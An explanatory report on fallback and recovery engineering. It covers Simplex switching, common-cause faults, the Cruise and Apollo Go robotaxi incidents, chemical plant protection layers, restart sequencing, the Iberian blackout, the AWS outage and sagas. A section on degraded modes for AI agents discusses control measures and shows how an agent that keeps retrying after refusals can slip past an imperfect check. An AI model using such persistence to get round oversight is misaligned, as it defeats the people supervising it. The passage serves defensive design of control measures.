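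If a person has to brake instead and takes 3 seconds to respond, the car travels 45 metres before braking and the limit becomes 67.5 metres. The table also includes a wet road that halves the braking force, and a monitor that looks two intervals ahead. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses two intervals to ensure that the trusted controller runs at least once before the robot can leave the safe region.

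| Fallback | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, checks every 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| Automatic, looks two intervals ahead | 15 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Automatic, wet road | 7.5 m | 45 m | 52.5 m |
| Person who needs 3 seconds | 45 m | 22.5 m | 67.5 m |

If the obstacle comes into view at 50 metres on a dry road, automatic braking stops the car with at least 20 metres to spare. With the human fallback, the car is still travelling at about 13 metres per second when it hits the obstacle. The person could stop in time only if the car approached at just under 12 metres per second or slower.

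These figures assume the car holds its speed until it brakes, but an untrusted controller might accelerate, and the switching rule covers every state the car could reach. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could be travelling at 16.5 metres per second by the next check, so the automatic limit on a dry road rises from 30 metres to about 35.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a more general version of this calculation. The designer finds the fastest rate at which the state can change, multiplies it by the time between checks, and shrinks the recoverable region by this margin. A larger margin reduces the risk of hitting the obstacle, but it causes more unnecessary braking, which is a hazard for the car behind.

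### Faults that disable the fallback too

According to Sha, the trusted part of the system must be protected from corruption by faults in the untrusted part, run on time, and work correctly despite every fault the designers planned for.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. Abdi and colleagues point out that if the monitor and both controllers share an operating system, a crash can stop all three. They add a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer from read-only memory if a critical task exceeds the longest time it should normally take. This works only if the restart is fast enough for the task to run again and still meet its deadline. They also assume that faults don't alter the sensor readings, which is a large assumption for a car or a chemical plant.

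A shared fault can make a main controller and its fallback much more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000, even though each is as reliable as before.

Identical copies of software are especially likely to fail together. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a velocity value was too large for the navigation software's number format. The backup computer shut down, and the main one, which ran the same software, shut down within a tenth of a second. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

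*GURU* (2026) reports that software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls, and calls design diversity the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor for AI systems. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

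The same fault can also affect a human fallback. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the sensor that Lala (2019) identifies as a single point of failure gave false readings to both MCAS and the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). She survived with serious injuries.

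Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month because their collision-detection software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm investigating for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

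These findings come from Cruise and a firm it hired, but they are unflattering to the company. Cruise's initial report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

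In this crash, the fallback caused much of the harm. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a lane, but not when someone is under the car. The manoeuvre took only seconds, so remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent it.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any monitor can do in such cases. Take two situations that require opposite decisions, for example one with a person under the car and one without. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows a harmful action in the dangerous situation, and β the chance that it blocks a useful action in the harmless one. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

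α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the data are identical in harmless and dangerous cases, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car pull over in 90% of the harmless cases then has a β of 0.1, so it must also let the car pull over in at least 90% of the dangerous ones. A better monitor can't avoid this, so the designer has to provide better data or give up the manoeuvre after any collision. Cruise's car did have relevant data from its side camera, so its software could have done better with the sensors it had.

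### The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that its cars began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that police received the first calls at about 8.57 p.m. Some cars stopped on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

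A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the service had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside the cars.

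The police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding but were still investigating the exact cause. They said that everyone had got out safely and nobody was hurt. Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) 100 days after the stoppage, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also describes several rear-end collisions, and SOS buttons and in-car phones that failed to bring effective help. The commentary gives no source for its explanation, so the lost connection is an unconfirmed cause.

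If the report is right, this was a common-cause event like the San Francisco blackout, and a fallback that suits one car blocked roads when 100 cars used it at once. That would also explain the failed calls for help, if they depended on the same connection. But "system failure" could equally mean a faulty software update or a mistaken command from the cloud, and each cause would need a different fix.

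Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July, according to the commentary. A few weeks after the stoppage, China halted new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, Gioino reports. China had lifted the suspension by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

### A stricter minimal risk condition

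The standard SAE J3016 calls the safe state for automated vehicles a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A vehicle can meet this definition by moving onto the shoulder or by stopping in its current lane, so the cars in Wuhan could have met it while blocking an elevated highway.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a stop to count as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the San Francisco blackout, he said he had been pressing for this for four years. Under the standard's levels of driving automation, a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over when it can't continue, whereas a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that level 3 is the more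 appropriate classification for a car that would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" while waiting for remote help, if a human driver would not do the same.

The classification matters because a company can present a level 4 car as needing no human fallback. If the car stays in a traffic lane until remote staff answer, those staff are in practice part of the fallback, and that fallback fails whenever they are too busy or the connection is down. Smith wants companies and local officials to plan for both problems, and for robotaxis that block other robotaxis.

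A minimum standard that only required cars to leave the lane would encourage the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. Some roads have no shoulder, and a car whose sensors have failed may be safer staying where it is than moving. Smith's comparison with a human driver addresses much of this, since a competent driver would neither sit at a dark traffic light for several minutes nor drive on after hitting someone. But the comparison is harder to turn into a test, because regulators would have to specify what a competent driver would do in each situation.

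According to commentary on 凤凰网, a draft mandatory standard that China completed in June 2026 would require cars to carry out a "reasonable" control strategy using their own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Cars would then no longer depend on remote staff, though the word "reasonable" leaves it unclear where they may stop.

### Independent layers in chemical plants

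Chemical plants use several fallbacks. The ordinary control system holds the process steady, and if it fails, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator doesn't respond in time, an automatic trip shuts down the equipment. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens. Engineers call a safeguard an independent protection layer if it can prevent the accident alone and doesn't depend on another layer or on whatever started the problem.

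Independence allows engineers to multiply the layers' chances of failure. In an invented example, the polymer reactor loses cooling once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The expected frequency of an explosion is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years.

Now suppose an AI system both manages the cooling and filters the operator's alarms. A fault in it stops the cooling and hides the alarm, so the operator no longer counts as a separate layer and the expected frequency rises to once in 100,000 years. If the AI can also change the trip's limit, the same fault may disable the trip, which leaves only the relief valve and raises the frequency to once in 1,000 years. The frequency rises because one fault can now defeat several components, even though none of them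 has become less reliable.

This is why the throughput agent described earlier has no connection to the trip controller. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for separation in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* because it also keeps safety-critical software simpler. An AI or software checker placed in front of the agent doesn't automatically count as a protection layer either. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests industrial advice from language models, passes each recommendation through an independent evaluator but states that this evaluator is not a certified protection layer.

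#### Running the plant without the AI

The trip and relief valve can protect a plant from an AI fault, but they can't run it afterwards. Staff who have used AI recommendations for years may have lost the practice they need to run it manually, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. One proposal is therefore for plants to prove that they can operate for 72 hours with the AI layer switched off, instead of assuming that operators will "switch to manual".

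The plant would first define what triggers the fallback, such as corrupted sensor data, oscillations after an AI adjustment or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. Console operators would have written authority to turn the AI off without consulting a distant technical team. In a drill, the plant would measure how many mistakes they made and how long they took to stabilise the process, against a target of perhaps 30 minutes. Staff would keep the ordinary controls, alarms and trips but lose the AI's set-points, forecasts and alarm filtering.

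The proposal is plausible, but its evidence comes from other highly automated fields and a hypothetical exercise, not from measurements in chemical plants that use AI. Drills also reduce production and carry some risk, so a plant might start in a simulator or with one unit. A full 72-hour test is most justified where shutdown isn't a safe state, such as in a hospital or a power grid. A chemical plant that can shut down safely and tolerate the lost output may only need to prove that its staff can shut it down without the AI and then restart it in the right order.

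### Degraded modes for AI agents

An AI agent that works with files, email and payments can also fall back without stopping completely. The main options are to make its access read-only, revoke its credentials or hold its actions in a queue until someone checks them.

| Mode | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to files, records and settings | The agent may read private data and send it out in a web request |
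| Revoked credentials | New logins to the accounts concerned | An existing session may stay open, and a half-finished job stays half finished |
| Held actions | Emails, payments or releases that nobody has checked | The queue may grow, and an action may be out of date when someone releases it |

As with any limit on an agent, something other than the agent has to enforce all three.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes first slowing the agent's use of tools, then pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and finally shutting it down permanently. A hospital agent that tried to open the wrong patient's record could still summarise authorised charts while staff investigated. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) also treats fallback as a mode to design in advance. When a measurement passes a fixed threshold, the system loses some permitted actions.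 If the problem persists, it reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk remains high, a person must approve each commitment.

The Simplex switching rule also applies when an agent's limit is a number. If an agent can spend at most £50 a minute and a monitor checks its spending every ten minutes, it could spend £500 between checks. With a budget of £2,000, the monitor must freeze the agent's card once spending passes £1,500.

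Email is harder because a single message can cause harm, and no trusted controller can recall it. The system has to check each message before sending it, and someone has to define what makes a message harmful. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting Simplex to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware, as an open question.

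Agents can also try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues calculate what happens if a check wrongly allows 5% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k attempts, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. The agent doesn't need to be malicious, only persistent. Switching it to read-only after three refusals would limit the chance to about 14%. If the check makes the same decision about every version of a proposal, retrying gains nothing. Wan and colleagues' own solution is to define the whole set of permitted actions before the agent proposes anything, and to use the fallback for everything outside it. Their guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to act and the permitted set contains no harmful action.

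Little direct evidence shows that these degraded modes work for agents. *AGENTSAFE* contains a plan for testing but no results, and *Assured Autonomy* is conceptual. The closest practical evidence is Anthropic's test of auto mode, in which a separate program blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. That result supports checking actions before they run, but it doesn't show whether an interrupted task was left in a safe condition. Dai and colleagues warn that a second AI model is a weak safeguard because it often shares the first model's data and blind spots.

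Khan and colleagues suggest requiring a hospital agent to halt within 200 milliseconds of an unauthorised attempt to open a record, with 99.9% reliability. Their test plan has 50 to 100 scenarios. Even if the agent halted in time in all 100, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30 times what the requirement allows.

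## Recovering in the right order

Sequenced recovery returns a halted agent or a shut-down plant from a safe state to normal operation in the order its dependencies require, with a check before each step. Restarting in the wrong order can cause a second failure, which may be worse than the first if equipment is already damaged or backup supplies have run down.

### A cooling plant with four steps

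Suppose a factory pumps water through a jacket around a machine that gives off 1,000 kilowatts of heat. After a shutdown, the staff have four things to restore:

- **Sensors and trips**, which measure temperature and flow and cut off the heat if either passes a limit.
- **Coolant flow**, which carries the heat away.
- **Heat load**, which returns when the machine starts working again.
- **The optimiser**, a program that adjusts the pump speed to save electricity.

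The sensors come back before the pumps, because without sensors nobody could tell whether a pump was moving water or running dry. The heat load returns only once water is flowing. The optimiser comes back after the heat load, because otherwise it would calculate that the pumps can run at minimum speed.

The four recovery steps can be done in 24 orders. Six remain if the sensors must come first, three if flow must also come before heat, and one if heat must also come before the optimiser.

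Suppose the staff restore the heat before the flow, when the jacket holds 1,000 kilograms of still water at 30 degrees. It takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, so the temperature rises by

1,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4.2) ≈ 0.24 degrees per second,

or about 14 degrees a minute. It reaches the trip's limit of 80 degrees after three and a half minutes. If the pumps take four minutes to fill the pipes and deliver water, even starting the heat and the pumps together is too early.

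In that case the trip shuts the plant down a second time. If the staff haven't restored the trip either, the water boils after about five minutes. Starting the pumps then could do further damage, because cold water can crack hot metal.

If operators restore the optimiser before the heat load, the cooling can fail later. At the normal flow of 12 kilograms a second, the water warms by about 20 degrees in the jacket. With no heat to remove, the optimiser might cut the flow to 3 kilograms a second, which looks like a sensible saving. When the full load returns, the water would warm by about 80 degrees, far past the limit, unless the pumps speed up in time.

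Most plants have more than one acceptable order because some steps are independent. For example, staff could restore the optimiser at any point if it controlled a different machine, and four of the 24 possible orders would then work.

### Hold points and waiting times

Restarting in the right order doesn't help if a step only appears to have worked. A hold point pauses the restart until a person or a program confirms a stated condition. The values below are invented.

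| Step | Check before going on | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and trips | Two thermometers agree to within a degree, and a test signal activates the trip | Repair them and start nothing else |
| Coolant flow | The flow stays at 12 kilograms a second for ten minutes | Stop the pumps |
| A quarter of the heat | The water warms by about 5 degrees | Remove the heat and keep the pumps running |
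| All of the heat | The water warms by about 20 degrees | Go back to a quarter |
| Optimiser | For an hour, it suggests safe pump speeds while the pumps ignore them | Leave it off |

Each check measures a result instead of confirming that someone gave a command. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

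The trial with a quarter of the heat also tests the flow meter. If the water warms by 10 degrees instead of the expected 5, about half as much water is flowing as the meter shows. The staff can discover this while the plant still has plenty of margin.

A plant can also switch in and out of its fallback repeatedly. Suppose a partly blocked filter makes the water warm by 2 degrees a minute when the heat is on, and the water cools at the same rate when the heat is off. If the plant turns the heat off at 80 degrees and back on at 79, it will complete a cycle every minute. Each cycle wears the valves and strains the metal.

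Engineers can separate the two thresholds, so that the plant removes the heat at 80 degrees but doesn't restore it until the water has cooled to 50. The cycle then takes half an hour. They can also set a minimum time in the fallback, such as 20 minutes, however quickly the temperature drops. The wait has to be long enough for the original fault to reappear, since a ten-minute wait won't reveal a leak that takes 40 minutes to lower the pressure.

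Neither measure unblocks the filter, so the plant also needs a limit on automatic restarts. Once it reaches that limit, it stays in the fallback until a person has found the cause.

### What a supervisor can and cannot prevent

Control theory offers a way to find out whether any set of rules could bring a plant back safely. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) describes a plant as a set of states and the events that move it between them. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as switching on the heat, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a pump failure.

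In this theory, a supervisor is a rule, usually a program, that determines which controllable events may happen next, based on everything that has happened so far. It doesn't force events to happen, and it can't disable uncontrollable ones.

Let K be the set of event sequences the supervisor is meant to allow, including their beginnings, and L the set of sequences the plant can physically produce. K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event u,

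if su is in L, then su is in K.

No uncontrollable event may take the plant from permitted to forbidden behaviour. A supervisor is nonblocking if a completed state can still be reached from every state it allows.

In the cooling plant, each of the four parts is on or off, which gives 16 states. Only five of them respect the dependencies:

1. Everything is off.
2. The sensors and trips are on.
3. The sensors, trips and flow are on.
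4. The sensors, trips, flow and heat are on.
5. Everything is on, which is the completed state.

The supervisor can keep the restart on this path by disabling "heat on" until the flow has returned, and likewise for the other steps. But if a pump fails while the heat is on, the plant enters a forbidden state with heat and no flow. The supervisor can't disable the failure, so it could avoid this state only by never allowing the heat, which would make the completed state unreachable. No supervisor for this plant can therefore guarantee both that the forbidden state is avoided and that the completed state can be reached.

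The engineers have to change the plant instead. If a hard-wired trip cuts off the heat and the optimiser whenever the flow stops, a pump failure returns the plant directly to the state with only the sensors and trips on. The engineers can reasonably treat the failure and the trip as a single event, because the trip acts within seconds and still water takes minutes to overheat. The permitted behaviour is now controllable with respect to pump failures. It is also nonblocking, because the remaining steps lead to completion from each of the five states, provided somebody can repair the pump.

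A restart can get stuck even if the plant never enters a forbidden state, in which case its supervisor is blocking. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that the pumps may start only after the optimiser has set their speed. The optimiser requires heat, which requires flow, which now requires the optimiser, so the staff can restore the sensors but nothing else.

In a companion paper the same year, Wonham and Ramadge showed that there is always a largest set of permitted behaviour that a supervisor can enforce, although it may be empty. For a plant with a finite number of states, a program can find this set by removing the forbidden states, then any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one, then any state that can no longer reach completion, and repeating these steps until there are no more states to remove. For the cooling plant without the hard-wired trip, the program removes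 all 16 states.

The method has practical limits. Each extra part doubles the number of states, so a plant with 30 pumps and valves has over a billion. Nonblocking also doesn't guarantee that the plant will finish its restart, only that it can. A plant whose pump fails at every attempt can still be nonblocking, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

### Language models that plan a recovery

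Engineers can build such a supervisor only for states and events they have listed. A research group at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg is testing whether language models can propose a recovery when nobody has written a rule for the fault. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, divide the work as follows:

1. **Monitoring:** conventional software compares the plant's readings with their normal range and reports a fault.
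2. **Planning:** a language model chooses an operating state to aim for and a route to it.
3. **Action:** a language model turns the route into commands for pumps and valves, or into new set-points.
4. **Simulation:** a digital twin, which is a software model of the plant, carries out the commands.
5. **Validation:** fixed checks establish whether the simulated plant recovered in time without breaking a limit.

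The language model never has the authority to carry out its own proposal. If the proposal fails, the system gives the model the reason and requests another. If this produces no acceptable plan within the time allowed, a separate safety system takes over.

#### Routes and set-points

Some recoveries take a plant through a sequence of discrete operating states, and others change its set-points. In the cooling plant, restoring flow before heat is a sequence, while limiting heat to 600 kilowatts because a filter is blocked is a set-point change.

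Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that routes and set-points need different checks. A program can quickly compare a route with a list of permitted transitions, much as Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor would. A set-point can be within its permitted range and still be unreachable, for example a lower temperature when the plant's cooling is already at maximum. Only a simulation or the plant itself will reveal this.

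Many recoveries need a change of route followed by new set-points. According to the tutorial, a model may confuse these two stages and respond to a bad set-point by changing the route.

#### Results on two simulated plants

The group tested routes on a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. It tested set-point changes on a stirred chemical reactor with PID control of temperature, level and inflow. The table gives the number of successful recoveries in ten runs with each of two small OpenAI models.

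| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Degraded pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1-mini therefore succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 64. (The published totals for the mixing unit are ten runs higher for each model, probably because they include trials without a fault.)

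GPT-4o-mini failed in a different way in each of its three weak cases. With the degraded pump, it chose a suitable state but also switched on the main pump, which the plan didn't call for. With the faulty sensor, it sent liquid through the bypass although the normal path was still usable. With the stuck valve, whenever its first proposal failed the simulation, it kept proposing set-points that also failed until it had used up its five retries, so telling a model why it is wrong doesn't always help.

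The reactor tests also counted a run as a failure if the conventional fallback took over, even when the plant kept operating. These figures therefore measure how often the model found a recovery, not how often it would have caused an accident. A successful recovery could also be partial. With the fouled cooling surface, recovery meant feeding the reactor more slowly and accepting lower production.

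Recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and model. That would be fast enough for the cooling plant, where still water takes three and a half minutes to reach the limit, but too slow for a fault that needs a response in milliseconds.

Both plants were simulated. The mixing unit imitates a real laboratory rig in Hamburg, but the models never controlled it. Also, even with ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be about one in four.

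A more basic difficulty is that the case for using a language model is strongest when a fault is new, but the digital twin can simulate only faults that somebody has modelled. The experiments also told the language model what the fault was, which operators in a real emergency often have to work out. The results support using a language model to suggest recoveries from known faults where a good simulation exists, but provide little evidence about unforeseen faults.

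#### An earlier test with real heaters

The group did use real equipment in an earlier study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), in which GPT-3.5 had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. Its average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller. The model took 34 seconds on average to produce a command, and the temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so each command was based on out-of-date readings.

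The same study tested route planning on randomly generated state machines with up to 25 states and no underlying plant. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, while a small Llama model found one in only 30% of the largest cases. A standard search algorithm would have found the shortest route every time. The tutorial acknowledges this and advises against using a language model where fixed rules already cover the problem.

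Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes but would still need a validator that encodes the plant's limits. The robot governance layer that Qin and colleagues tested had a similar success rate, recovering in 90.7% of cases, also in simulation.

### A robot that waits after each step

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of stepwise recovery on a real robot arm, which tightened the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes. The system is intended for a research facility where radiation keeps people away.

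The job has six steps. The robot approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the tool onto it, tightens it, loosens the tool's grip and moves away. After each step, the robot waits for the operator to validate the result. If the operator or the system detects a fault, the supervising software returns the robot to its last known safe state. The operator can then repeat the step or take manual control through a device that transmits the forces on the robot to the operator's hand.

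The operator is therefore in the loop between steps and on the loop during them.

In 20 trials the researchers simulated a failure of the bolt driver and had the operator tighten the bolt by remote control. This worked 19 times. In the other trial the robot collided with itself, which the operator hadn't anticipated even though the screen showed the arm's position. The operator took between 3 and 10 seconds to take control.

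One experienced operator performed all these trials, so the 95% success rate mainly shows that the method can work. The researchers caused the faults deliberately and emulated the vision system that would normally locate the bolt.

A validation step depends on what the operator can see. In one test the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was about 4 centimetres off and assumed the operator would approve it by mistake. The operator noticed the error on camera during the next step and took over. Some errors would pass every check, because the operator judges the finished joint by its appearance and the force used to tighten it, and a joint that passes both checks can still leak.

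A robot also has to survive the fault before it can return to a safe state. When the researchers misaligned the tool, a robot with rigid control pressed so hard that its safety stop activated in all 20 trials, and someone had to reset it manually. With a controller that yields on contact, the peak force dropped from 163 newtons to 50 and the safety stop never activated.

### The Iberian grid after 28 April 2025

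Restarting a national grid after a total blackout is a much larger ordering problem. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators can't simply switch them all back on.

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. The Spanish government's Committee for the Analysis of the Electricity Crisis, in *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), timed the loss of voltage at 12:33:30. Digital Substation, citing the final investigation, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900.

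A panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, carried out that investigation and found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid generator disconnections among the factors that combined to cause the collapse.

Operators had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand by 7 a.m. the next day, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid. They started partly from power supplied by neighbouring countries. Red Eléctrica states that at 12.43 p.m., ten minutes after the collapse, the link with France restored power to a substation at Hernani, the first on the peninsula to recover. Spain's link to Morocco also helped the recovery, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025).

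The other starting point was black start, in which a power station starts without outside electricity. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because they need little power to let water into their turbines.

A black-start station first supplies a small area around it, called an island. Operators then connect customers in blocks. If a block is too large, the generators slow down and the island may collapse again. A district can draw more power than usual after an outage because all its fridges and air conditioners start together. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their frequency and voltage and bring their alternating currents into step.

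By 3.30 p.m. Spain had eight of these islands. Some of the first black-start attempts had failed and some lines had tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's factual report. Rebuilding in several places helps partly because a failed attempt mainly delays its own area.

The Spanish operator described the process as "gradual energization of the transmission grid as the generating units are connected", S&P Global reported. By about 5 p.m., parts of ten Spanish regions had electricity. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12.22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m. Nearly all Spanish customers had power again three hours later.

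The operators reconnected customers as they restored supply, a block at a time, because generators need some demand to run steadily. Grid operators repeat their sequence in each area and then again when they join the areas, while the staff in the cooling plant go through theirs once.

According to pv Europe, the expert panel attributed the recovery times, about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, to thorough restoration procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved. The panel's 49 members included staff from both countries' grid operators, although experts from two unaffected operators led it. The panel's explanation is plausible, but one recovery isn't enough to tell how much longer it would have taken without the procedures.

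### The AWS outage of October 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had no established procedure for one of the worst parts of their recovery from an outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the outage began in its Northern Virginia region at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted about 14 and a half hours. Engineers fixed the original fault in the first two hours and 37 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the outage came after the fix.

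#### A check that went out of date

The fault was in software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of a program apply new lists of addresses. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the last one applied.

One copy ran unusually slowly, and in the meantime another copy applied a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, because its check was out of date. The faster copy's clean-up routine deleted the old list as obsolete, which left the database with no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to intervene.

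The checks at a hold point can go out of date in the same way. If staff confirm the coolant flow at 9 a.m. but don't restore the heat until noon, they should check the flow again just before they do so.

#### Too much work at once

The addresses were back by 2.25 a.m., but AWS still couldn't start new virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on every physical server, which it maintains by checking the server every few minutes. These checks use DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage. When the database returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. This took so long that attempts timed out, and the program added new ones to the queue.

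This can stop all progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5,000 servers need leases, a program can set up 100 leases a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If the program works on all 5,000 at once, they would all need 50 minutes to finish, so every attempt expires first. If it works in batches of 500, each batch finishes in five minutes, and all the servers have leases after 50 minutes.

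AWS engineers tried several remedies. At 4.14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and by 5.28 every server had a lease.

#### Switching in and out

After the leases recovered, new virtual machines could start, but a backlog in the program that distributes network settings left them without working connections. Another program put some of them into service anyway, and they alternately failed and passed their health checks.

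AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, therefore kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. A waiting time is meant to prevent this repeated switching. The extra checks overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

At 9.36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back. By 10.36 network settings were reaching new machines at normal speed. Engineers began relaxing the limits on requests at 11.23 and finished at 1.50 p.m. At 2.09 they turned the automatic failover back on. In these steps they followed much the same order as in the cooling plant, restoring capacity first, then the full load, and the automatic adjustments last.

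This is AWS's own account, but it is detailed and admits several design faults. AWS said it would test lease recovery, limit incoming work according to queue length, and cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It also took the software that had deleted the addresses out of use worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### Actions that cannot be rolled back

The engineers at AWS could restore the missing addresses because they controlled the records. An AI agent that books rooms and sends emails changes things that its owner doesn't control. The best-known method for recovering from a half-finished job of this kind comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to run long transactions without locking other users out until they finished. They split a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and paired them with compensating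 transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on, that counteract their effects. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will take place:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ or T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent organising a training day plans to reserve a room, pay a £500 deposit, order lunch and then email 200 people. If it has paid the deposit but can't find a caterer, it undoes the completed steps in reverse order. It asks for the deposit back before cancelling the room, because the venue may need an active booking to process the refund.

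Compensation doesn't undo all of an action's effects, and for some actions it hardly helps. While the agent held the room, another group may have gone elsewhere, and the venue may keep part of the deposit.

| Action | Possible compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a room | Cancel it | A fee, and people who booked elsewhere |
| Pay a deposit | Request a refund | A delay, and perhaps a deduction |
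| Send an email | Send a correction | Recipients have read it and may have acted on it |
| Leak a password | Replace it | Anything an intruder copied or changed before then |
| Leak customer records | Warn the customers | The copies other people hold |

A sent message can't be rolled back because the sender doesn't control the recipient's copy or what the recipient remembers. Replacing a leaked password stops anyone from logging in with it again, but it doesn't retrieve files somebody has already downloaded.

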